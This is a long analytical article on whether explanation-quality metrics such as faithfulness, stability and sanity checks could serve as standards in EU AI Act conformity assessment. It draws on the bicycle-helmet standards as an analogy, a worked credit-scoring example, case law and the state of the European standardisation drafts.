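# Interpretability metrics as standards for AI conformity assessment

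## What are conformity assessment and explanation metrics?

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer or an outside body shows that a product meets the requirements that apply to it. It is routine for toys, lifts and protective equipment, and the European Union's AI Act extends it to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for certain listed purposes, such as credit scoring and hiring. Explanation metrics are computed scores for grading explanations of why an AI system produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI (many prefer the word "interpretability") develop both the methods that produce these explanations and the metrics that grade them. The question here is whether the scores are good enough for a standard or an audit protocol to rely on, both for high-risk systems and for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

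### A bicycle helmet, from the law to the laboratory

Personal protective equipment illustrates the parts of the procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/425* (2016), which covers this equipment, requires gear meant for collisions to be "sufficiently shock-absorbent" to prevent injury. It requires protection only up to the impact energy beyond which the gear would be too bulky or heavy to wear, and it gives no number from which a manufacturer could work out how thick to make the foam.

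The number is set in EN 1078, a technical standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). According to *A Review of Cyclist Head Injury*, the standard requires the peak acceleration of the head to stay below 250 g, or 250 times the acceleration of gravity, when the helmet strikes a flat anvil at 5.42 metres per second. In the accompanying test, a laboratory straps the helmet to a dummy head, drops the two together from about a metre and a half and reads the peak from a sensor inside the head. CEN's *Helmets for cyclists*, a draft of the next edition, specifies seven helmets for each head size: one heated to 50 °C, two chilled below freezing, one aged with moisture and ultraviolet light, two at room temperature and one in reserve in case of doubt.

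The EU regulation also determines who must check equipment, according to its risk. Where the risk is minimal, the manufacturer assesses the product alone. Bicycle helmets are in the middle category, because the regulation lists bicycle falls among neither the minimal risks nor the gravest ones. For this category, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments, must examine a specimen of the design, according to the British certifier BSI (2026). The United States relies more on manufacturers and importers, who issue the certificates themselves under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*. They base these on a "reasonable testing program" and must keep its records for at least three years. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) write in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* that suppliers' own declarations generally suit cases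 where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls work well.

### Laws, standards, guidance and certificates

A standard is a document that a recognised body adopts by consensus for repeated use. Unlike a law, it is voluntary in most cases. A helmet maker, for example, may ignore EN 1078 and prove by other means that its product absorbs enough shock. Few would want to, because a product that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard is harmonised when the European Commission has requested it to support a law and has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission says this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the product does not comply.

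*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement in a standard and "should" marks a recommendation. A document made up only of guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption of conformity, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. A text saying that developers should consider measuring the quality of their explanations would therefore not give a company that presumption, and an auditor could not fail the company for skipping the measurement.

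A certificate is a statement by an independent body that a particular product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The bodies that write standards need not be the ones that certify. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) refers anyone who wants a certificate to an outside certifier.

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write standards for worldwide use and issue many of them jointly, including those on AI. In Europe, standards are written by CEN, its electrical counterpart CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI. CEN's members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Experts apply through one of these bodies to join JTC 21, the joint CEN-CENELEC committee that drafts European AI standards. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement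 institute, the United States relies mostly on private non-profit organisations, and the American National Standards Institute coordinates their work. NIST publishes methods and advice but has no regulatory powers.

Standards can also be divided into performance standards and design standards. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the maker, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge. They recommend performance standards where possible because these leave room for invention. For AI, a design standard would be a rule that every lender must use one named explanation technique. A performance standard would require the explanation to reach a certain score, however it was produced, and would therefore need a metric.

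### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on personal loans. Under the AI Act, the company that developed the model and put it on the market is the provider, and the bank is the deployer. The model estimates each applicant's probability of default from a dozen features, including income, existing debt, late payments and time in the current job. The bank refuses anyone above 20%. One applicant scores 31%, and the software returns a short table along with the refusal. According to the table, the average applicant scores 14%; this applicant's debt added 9 percentage points, two late payments added 6, a short time in the job added 5, and a good income subtracted 3.

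The table is an explanation, which is an understandable account of why an AI system produced an output or behaves as it does. A sentence telling the applicant that they would have received the loan with half the debt would also be an explanation. The table is an attribution, a type of explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output.

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. If debt weighed most, changing the applicant's debt to an ordinary level should lower the model's estimate more than a comparable change to time in the job. A loan officer may find the table convincing even though the model relied on the applicant's postcode, which would make the table plausible but unfaithful.

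Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An applicant who earns ten euros a month more than another, and is otherwise identical, should receive nearly the same table. If the leading reason changes from debt to time in the job without a similar change in the model's behaviour, the explanation is of little use to either applicant.

A sanity check is a test that any sound explanation method should pass. In a well-known version, an engineer scrambles the model's learned parameters so that its outputs no longer relate to credit risk, then runs the explanation method again. If debt still tops the table with 9 points, the method was describing the applicant's data and hardly depended on the model.

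### Scoring the model and scoring the explanation

These explanation metrics compare the table with the model, or one table with another, so they don't measure how well the model does its job. Accuracy measures that by comparing the model's output with what actually happens. The bank can measure accuracy by waiting to see who repays, at least among the people it lent to.

An inaccurate model can still have faithful explanations. For example, if a coding error in the income field makes a model turn away good customers, a faithful explanation of its refusals would reveal the error. An accurate model can also come with an explanation that misstates the reasons for its decisions, so an auditor cannot use a high accuracy figure in the provider's technical file to judge whether the explanations are faithful.

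Explanations are also harder to check than predictions. An assessor can check a loan model's accuracy against whether borrowers repaid. If the model is a plain weighted sum, the assessor can also read each input's true contribution from the weights. A large neural network offers no such reference, so explanation metrics have to rely on indirect evidence of the model's reasons, often obtained by altering the input and observing the output. Accuracy metrics are more mature, and the Joint Research Centre's brief reflects this. According to the brief, standards on accuracy should help providers select suitable metrics and thresholds. For transparency, it calls for information that is comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable, but mentions no metric.

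### What an auditor needs from a metric

An auditor can rely on a score only if it measures what the requirement is about (validity), two competent testers would get the same result from the same system (reproducibility), and someone can justify the pass mark. People have worked on all three for helmets for decades, which gives a fair idea of how much work is involved.

Validity can fail even when the test works well. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a standard for the electrical safety of coffee pots that covers the cord but leaves out the heating element. The standard for bicycle helmets has a similar gap. *How Well Do Popular Bicycle Helmets Protect* (Baker, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 models popular with British cyclists, all of which met EN 1078. The helmets were dropped at 6.5 metres per second onto a sloping anvil, so that the dummy head twisted as it would in many real falls. The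 estimated risk of diffuse brain injuries caused by rotation was 4.21 times as high in the worst helmet as in the best. The ratio was 1.76 for skull fractures and similar injuries, which the standard's straight-line measure does track. Meeting the standard was therefore little guide to how well a helmet protected against rotational injury, one of the main ways cyclists are hurt.

The refused loan raises a similar worry: a score measures how well the table matches the model, while the legal requirement concerns what a person can understand or do with the table. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) describes a persistent gap between existing explanation methods and legal requirements. The paper proposes combining experts' ratings of each method's properties into a compliance score. This score can help someone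 choose a method, but it doesn't establish whether the particular table the applicant receives is any good.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission needed an experiment to find out whether helmet tests were reproducible across different equipment. When drafting its mandatory bicycle helmet rule, it proposed to allow only one of the two drop rigs in common use, in case they gave different readings. Manufacturers objected to the cost. Commission staff then compared the rigs across seven laboratories, using three helmet models and two types of anvil. The Commission's *Safety Standard for Bicycle Helmets* (1998) reports that the choice of rig made no appreciable difference in most combinations. The one clear exception involved a sequence of impacts that the final rule excludes for other reasons. The rule accepts both rigs, but to calibrate them, each laboratory must drop a metal sphere onto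 a rubber pad and get three readings between 380 and 425 g, no more than 20 g apart.

AI systems make this condition harder to meet. Bisconti and Galisai note that the same model, given the same input and nominally the same settings, can return different outputs between runs. They suggest that standards define how much variation in a measured property is acceptable, rather than require identical outputs. Explanation metrics add further variation because many attribution methods rely on random sampling. Two laboratories could therefore produce different attribution tables for the same refused applicant before scoring them.

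Helmet regulators were most openly short of evidence when setting the pass mark. In 1995 the US Commission proposed a stricter limit for children under five, 250 g instead of 300 g, along with a lighter dummy head. The change would have pushed makers towards softer foam, which cushions a mild blow better but crushes flat sooner in a violent crash and stops protecting. Whether this would help depended on which kind of blow was injuring small children. The Commission could not determine that from the available data, and it kept 300 g for everyone. Pass marks also cannot be compared without considering their tests. The European limit of 250 g looks stricter than the American 300 g, but the American test drops the helmet onto a flat anvil from a greater height, two metres.

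A limit can also be set so that hardly anything fails it. CEN's draft adds a rotation limit of 35 radians per second to close the gap in the present standard. In the tests by Baker and colleagues at the same impact speed, the highest reading among the 30 helmets was 29.9. If the draft's procedure gives similar results, all 30 would pass, including the one with four times the risk of the best.

Standard-setters are reluctant to set numerical thresholds for AI performance, let alone for explanations. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that European standard-setting typically avoids hard normative questions, and that existing standards on software testing and machine-learning evaluation cover procedure more than acceptable levels of performance. Bisconti and Galisai would leave thresholds to sector-specific standards. They argue that a general AI standard cannot set ones that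 make sense in every sector, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A standard for lenders would then have to specify how faithful the table must be. To defend that figure, as the helmet regulators tried to defend theirs, the standard's writers would need evidence of how often explanations that score 0.6 mislead applicants, and how often those that score 0.8 do.

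## What does EU law require an explanation to do?

The AI Act imposes duties that an explanation could help a company meet, but it sets no passing score for explanations and does not mention faithfulness or stability scores. Sovrano and colleagues describe three layers of these duties: technical documentation for the authorities, transparency and oversight for deployers, and explanations for the people a decision affects. A metric in a standard would have to help show that a company has met one of these duties, and the wording of each duty limits what a score could prove.

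*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk systems and changes parts of the assessment procedure, but it does not change the wording of the provisions on explanation. The law firm Osborne Clarke provides the combined text in its marked-up edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

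### What the bank's staff must be able to do

Article 13 requires providers to make the operation of a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In the loan example, a loan officer who sees the figure of 31% must be able to tell what it estimates, how it compares with other applicants' figures and where the model tends to be wrong.

The provider must also supply instructions for use that describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities and characteristics for providing information that helps to explain its output. If the software returns a table of contributions with each refusal, the instructions should therefore describe that feature, and could include a faithfulness score. The instructions must be correct as well as clear, so a provider that presented an unfaithful table as the model's true reasons would have trouble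 complying.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able "to correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

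The word "correctly" in Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to requiring faithfulness. Even a clear table will lead the loan officer to misread the refusal if it is unfaithful. But Article 14 concerns what the officer understands, and an officer can still misunderstand a faithful table. The table may have forty rows and be too long to follow, or the officer may take a contribution of 9 points for debt to mean that paying off the debt would lower the estimate by exactly 9 points. A high faithfulness score is therefore only partial evidence of compliance. A trial in which loan officers use the table to spot bad refusals would provide more direct evidence.

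### Testing and the technical file

The best textual argument for explanation metrics comes from Article 9, on risk management. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Testing must also ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Together, these provisions suggest that a provider must test whether deployers can interpret the output, and must choose the metric and the threshold before testing.

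The provider still chooses the test and the pass mark. It could give fifty loan officers a quiz about sample refusals, require 90% of them to pass, and never compute a faithfulness score. Fixing the threshold beforehand prevents the provider from setting a pass mark just below results it has already seen, but not from choosing an easy test.

Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is much more explicit. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, although the Act does not specify a number. Providers must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". The Act contains no similar duty to declare how good an explanation is.

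Explanations might count as part of a system's performance if the provider markets them. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which depends on what the provider says in its sales materials, instructions and other documents. A company that promotes its loan software for its explanations could hardly deny that explaining is part of the purpose, but a company that sells only default estimates could. This argument is a poor basis for a general standard because it would cover some providers and not others with identical models.

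The technical documentation is the file from which authorities and notified bodies judge compliance. Annex IV lists its contents, and three of its points matter here:

- Point 2(b) calls for the general logic of the system, the main design choices, what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its different parameters. This describes the model as a whole. A provider might support it with contributions averaged over thousands of applicants, but a well-written account would also do.
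- Point 2(e) calls for an assessment of the oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. An assessment has to reach a judgement on whether the table of contributions works, and explanation metrics are one way to support that judgement.
- Point 2(g) calls for the metrics the provider used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with other relevant requirements, together with test logs and signed, dated test reports.

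Point 2(g) does not require a faithfulness metric, but if a provider relies on one to show that it meets Article 13, the metric and the test reports belong in the file, where an authority can examine them. Annex IV also requires the provider to explain why the performance metrics suit the particular system. Smaller companies may provide all this in a simplified form.

### Must the software explain each refusal?

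Lenders have long used scorecards that give points for each answer on an application form. A loan officer with the instructions can add up the points and see why an applicant scored too low. With a large neural network, the officer may know how the model behaves on average but not why it refused a particular applicant. It is disputed whether Article 13 requires the provider to make such individual refusals understandable to the officer.

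Some researchers take the broad view. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) states that the Act "mandates explainability" for high-risk AI systems. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) says the aim of Article 13 includes usable explanations. It proposes cards that communicate explanations of individual decisions and suggests that these "could help" providers meet the article's requirements.

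The wording gives this view some support. Article 13 refers to interpreting the system's output, and a 31% estimate is hard to use appropriately without some idea of what it was based on. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard or reverse the output. An officer who knows only how the model behaves on average has little basis for overruling it in a particular case.

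On the narrow view, Article 13 requires only good information about the system. The system's "operation" has to be transparent, mainly through the instructions for use, which the provider writes before anyone has applied for a loan. The phrase "where applicable" implies that some high-risk systems have no explanatory capabilities to describe. Supporters of this view can also point to Article 86, which covers explanations of individual decisions separately and places the duty on the deployer. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a bank that bought its model can hardly explain refusing a loan unless the provider has given it the means to do so.

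The text best supports a position between the two. Article 13 requires that the deployer be able to interpret the output, but leaves the means to the provider. Good instructions may be enough for a scorecard, but for a neural network the provider may also need to explain individual outputs in some way.

The answer matters for metrics because a faithfulness score can be calculated only when there is an explanation to grade. If the broad view is right, a standard could require every provider of a high-risk system to report a faithfulness score. Otherwise, it could require the score only from providers that supply explanations of individual outputs, and it would need a rule for deciding who must supply them. A careless rule could reward providers for removing explanations from their software, since software without explanations could not fail the test.

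The Commission could settle much of this, because the amended Article 96 provides for guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15. The draft guidelines it released on 19 May 2026 address the prior question of which systems count as high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

### What the applicant can demand

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the bank. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

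The explanation Article 86 requires is broader than an account of the model. If the loan officer also doubted the applicant's payslips, the bank would have to mention it, and comparing the table with the model would not reveal the omission. Article 86 also falls outside conformity assessment, which the Act defines as showing that a system meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. A harmonised standard could help the provider show compliance with Articles 13 and 14, but following it would not create a presumption that the bank's letter to the applicant was good enough.

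Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides such a right for decisions based solely on automated processing, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what it requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford the contract.

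An Austrian court had found the explanation inadequate, and a second court, in Vienna, had to decide what the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who said the customer should get her input data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the customer should get a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

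The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, because its main purpose is to let her express her point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet these conditions. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

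This makes faithfulness a legal condition, because an account that does not match the profiling fails to describe what the company actually applied. But the Court offered no way to measure faithfulness. The judgment also shows that faithfulness is not enough. The Court rejected the complete formula as an explanation, although the formula would describe the calculation perfectly and so get the top score under a standard that graded only faithfulness.

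An explanation of how different data would have changed the result, as the Court suggested, is easier to check than a table of contributions. If the bank tells the applicant that half the debt would have meant approval, a tester can halve the debt, run the model again and see whether the estimate falls below 20%. This test requires no faithfulness score or agreement on a baseline. But it checks only that statement, and the model may still have relied heavily on something the bank left out.

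Companies often object that outsiders could copy their models. Under the ruling, a company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An authority could therefore compare an explanation with the real model even if the person never sees the model. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not settle what "clear and meaningful" means in the AI Act. But the two rights serve similar purposes, and courts may well interpret them similarly.

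### How a metric would gain legal force

Suppose experts agree on a faithfulness test for attribution tables and want every table to score at least 0.7. Researchers could publish the test and companies could adopt it without any legal effect. The test and its threshold would have to pass through several stages under Articles 40 and 41 before a score could support a presumption of conformity.

The Commission first asks the European standardisation organisations to develop standards. Its requests must cover every requirement in Section 2, including transparency and human oversight, and it must consult the member states' AI Board and other stakeholders beforehand. If the organisations accept, their technical committees draft the standards. The July amendments also require the Commission to request standards, or similar documents, that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product law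 together.

After a standardisation organisation adopts a standard, it proposes it to the Commission, which assesses it before citing it in the Official Journal. The Act also allows the Commission to cite a standard "with a restriction". The 0.7 rule could therefore appear in a published standard without giving a presumption of conformity, if the Commission excluded that clause.

Once a harmonised standard is cited in the Official Journal, systems that follow it are presumed to conform only with the requirements it covers. For example, a clause on faithfulness might cover the part of Article 14 on correctly interpreting a system's output, but it would not cover the clarity of the instructions. Providers that did not follow the standard would have to describe in the technical file how they meet the legal requirements by other means.

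Standards for high-risk AI systems have been slow to appear. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. The European Union cites the delay as a reason for postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

If no suitable standard arrives, the Commission may write the rules itself as common specifications. It can do this only if it has requested a standard and the standards organisations have declined, missed the deadline, or delivered one that does not meet the request or does too little for fundamental rights. There must also be no relevant standard cited in the Official Journal, and none that the Commission expects to cite there within a reasonable period. The Commission adopts the specifications through a procedure in which representatives of the member states vote, and it must repeal them when it cites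 a standard on the same requirements.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard but leave less freedom, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the specifications contained the 0.7 rule, a provider using a different test would have to show that its test was just as demanding. Different faithfulness metrics measure different things, so it is hard to see how a provider could show this.

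The presumption does not protect a provider from later action. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, can evaluate a system it suspects of presenting a risk and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority can also trace the fault to a shortcoming in the standard, which may lead the Commission to reconsider the citation. Under Article 82, the authority can demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It could therefore still act against a loan model whose tables scored 0.8 if those tables turned out to hide discrimination.

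### Who would compute the score

Most providers of systems listed in Annex III would assess their own explanations. Under Article 43, the type of system determines who does the assessment, and the amended Act sets different starting dates for different types.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses conformity | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as credit scoring and hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
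| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if it has applied the harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law designates | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Even under the new dates, some systems will be exempt. For example, a provider that lawfully places a credit model on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

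The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because lawmakers did not postpone that part of the Act. But they postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much an applicant could gain from Article 86 before December 2027.

In its own assessment, known as internal control, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the design process and later monitoring match the documentation. For the loan software, the provider's staff would choose the sample of applicants, run the faithfulness test, compute the score and decide whether it passed. No outsider would have to see the result before the first bank used the model.

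The Commission can bring notified bodies into the assessment of credit scoring, hiring and the other uses that now rely on internal control. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. For now, the main outside check comes from market surveillance authorities, which can ask for the file after the system is on sale. This check would be of limited use if the standard let providers choose their own samples and settings, because an authority could repeat the calculation exactly and get the same flattering score.

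The consequences of skipping a metric would depend on the provider. A maker of biometric software that left out the faithfulness test would have applied only part of the standard and would need a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The manufacturer can use that option only if it has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A supplier of loan software could leave out the test without needing a notified body, because it assesses itself either way.

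When a notified body takes part, Annex VII allows it to demand further evidence or tests, and requires it to carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can also obtain access to the training and test data where relevant. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and made a reasoned request.

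That restriction affects some metrics more than others. Many faithfulness and stability tests only require the tester to submit inputs and observe the outputs, for example by changing the applicant's debt and recording the new estimate. The sanity check that scrambles the model's learned parameters requires access to those parameters. The notified body could ask the provider to run the check and submit the results, but it would then have to trust that the provider scrambled the right model and reported every run.

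## What have standards bodies written about explanation quality?

Standards bodies have written at length about how to explain AI systems, but much less about how to judge the explanations. ISO and IEC have defined the terms, the engineers' association IEEE has graded systems by the kinds of explanation they offer, and NIST has made accuracy one of its principles for explainable AI. None has set a minimum faithfulness score for an explanation like the refused applicant's table. The European standards on transparency and human oversight, which could give such a score legal weight, were still drafts in December 2026.

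### What the Commission asked for

The European committees work from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), usually cited as C(2025) 3871. It replaced a 2023 request that predated the final text of the AI Act. It covers ten areas, including transparency, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC missed the delivery deadline of 31 August 2025. The decision expires on 28 February 2027, so standards that take longer will probably need an extension or a new request.

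The best argument for a metric is in the request's general requirements, which require every harmonised standard to include, where applicable, "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance". The Commission also describes harmonised standards as performance-based. A clause that only required a "meaningful" table of contributions would fall short, because two assessors could disagree about whether the same table was meaningful. Suppose the clause instead required that, whenever the table lists debt as the main reason, the model's estimate must fall when a tester halves the debt. Both assessors could run that test and get the same answer.

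But a criterion can be objectively verifiable without measuring quality. A tester can easily confirm that the software displays the three features with the largest contributions. That check doesn't establish whether those features drove the refusal, and nothing in the request prevents a committee from checking only the display.

The request also ties standards to the state of the art, meaning a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that practitioners accept as good practice. According to the Commission, this "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". A committee therefore does not have to adopt a faithfulness metric just because researchers have published one. To adopt one, it would have to argue that the metric is mature, and any company that expected to score badly could object that the metric is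 still experimental.

The Commission explicitly asked for accuracy metrics. The standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics and levels, and to validate that these are effective. Where justified, the standards must also establish metrics for particular kinds of system, with defined levels to measure against. In the passages on transparency and human oversight, which are two sentences each, the Commission asked for specifications that comprehensively cover Articles 13 and 14 but did not mention metrics. Elsewhere the request refers to sector-specific requirements for human oversight, but the passage on oversight contains none.

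To cover Article 14 comprehensively, the committee has to address its provision on correctly interpreting the output. The request also defines accuracy as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". If a supplier designs its loan software to explain refusals as well as predict defaults, the quality of the explanations could count as accuracy. The request for metrics and levels would then apply to them. Like the argument from the Act's definition of performance, this one would apply only to suppliers that make explanation part of the product.

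Even a clause that contains a metric might carry no legal weight. Each standard must separate the clauses needed to comply with the Act from the rest, and must list in Annex Z which clauses correspond to which of the Act's requirements. A committee that could not agree to make a faithfulness test compulsory could keep it in the body of the standard but leave it out of the annex. Providers could then skip the test without losing the presumption of conformity.

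Publishing the test only as guidance would have the same weakness, since guidance cannot support the presumption. The Joint Research Centre expects the standard on human oversight to define what providers must consider when testing whether their oversight measures work, "involving natural persons as required". That suggests trials with loan officers more than computed scores. In its brief, the Centre also accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe oversight measures or accuracy metrics for every system, and warns that too many requirements, especially abstract or open ones, would be counterproductive. A committee that followed this advice would probably write a rule about how providers choose and justify their tests, and let them choose the metric.

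### Where the European drafts stand

By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was preparing another 35, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Five of them are relevant to explanations. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management system | Published; cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
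| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to national members for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In preparation in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Framework for conformity assessment | In preparation in July 2026 |

EN 18286, the quality management standard, supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have, among other things, written procedures for testing a system before, during and after its development. The European Commission also wanted the standard to cover much of what the Act requires of technical documentation. A provider that scores its explanations would therefore keep the test procedure and results in its quality management records. An auditor could check that staff had followed the procedure, but might find everything in order even if the metric measured very little.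 Because quality management is about how a company works, a standard on it would not be the place to set a minimum score for a particular explanation.

An explanation metric is more likely to appear in the draft on human oversight. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, lists a clause on "interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools". One part covers support for the people assigned to oversee the system, and another covers their training material. The clause takes up about a page. The preceding clause, on automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), includes a part on testing. No heading in the draft mentions faithfulness, stability or any other explanation metric.

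Testing the bias instead of the table has some merit. In a trial where loan officers try to spot bad refusals, a convincing but unfaithful table ought to make them miss more, so the trial would detect some bad explanations without requiring a definition of faithfulness. However, it would not detect an unfaithful table that the officers ignored, and a different group of officers might produce a different result.

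DIN's abstract describes the contents as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance", and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency draft in the same words. Either draft could therefore require a test ("shall"), recommend one ("should") or do neither, and comments from the national bodies can still change the wording.

The committee has renumbered these drafts, so their dates matter when looking them up. Part 1 once covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. In March 2026 the title of Part 3 was still "Transparency and human oversight", according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Older commentary on "prEN 18229-2" is therefore about accuracy and robustness, and the metrics it discusses are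 likely to be for the model's performance.

### Who chooses the test

If a committee does write a faithfulness clause, its members will choose the metric, the baseline and the pass mark. Whatever they choose, some companies' explanation methods will do better than others, so it would help to know who the members work for. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns on corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who draft AI standards and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants disclose their clients. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the standards work.

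In its reply, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. They comment on drafts and explain what the Act requires, but they have no vote and do not take part in the drafting. Once a standard is finished, staff of the Commission's AI Office will check it against the Act and the Commission's own request, with help from the Joint Research Centre. The Commission has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. It had already told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

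The Commission could therefore refuse to cite a transparency standard that lacked verifiable criteria, but it could not insert a pass mark of 0.7 into the committee's draft. If a pass mark caused problems after the standard was cited, the European Parliament or a member state could formally object, and the Commission would then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that transparency is important for measures that play such a large part in applying EU law, and suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open. The European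 Ombudsman's press notice, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), followed two days later.

Her suggestions are not binding. The Court of Justice recognised in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, so the finished standards are easier to obtain than the reasoning behind a pass mark. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission kept its 300 g helmet limit, it published its reasons. If JTC 21 chose a pass mark of 0.7 for faithfulness, outsiders would need a similar record to judge the choice, but the standard might contain only the number.

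### Reasons the model used and reasons that would do

The most detailed international document on explanation quality is ISO/IEC TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025. It is a technical specification, a form ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full standard is not expected soon. The document describes explanation methods and gives guidance on when each is suitable. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour, and accepts both "rationales" and "justifications" as reasons.

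A rationale is the information, or the analysis of that information, on which the system based its decision. For a single decision, it identifies one or more causes that affected the process. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected the system. An explanation can express either one in a form people understand.

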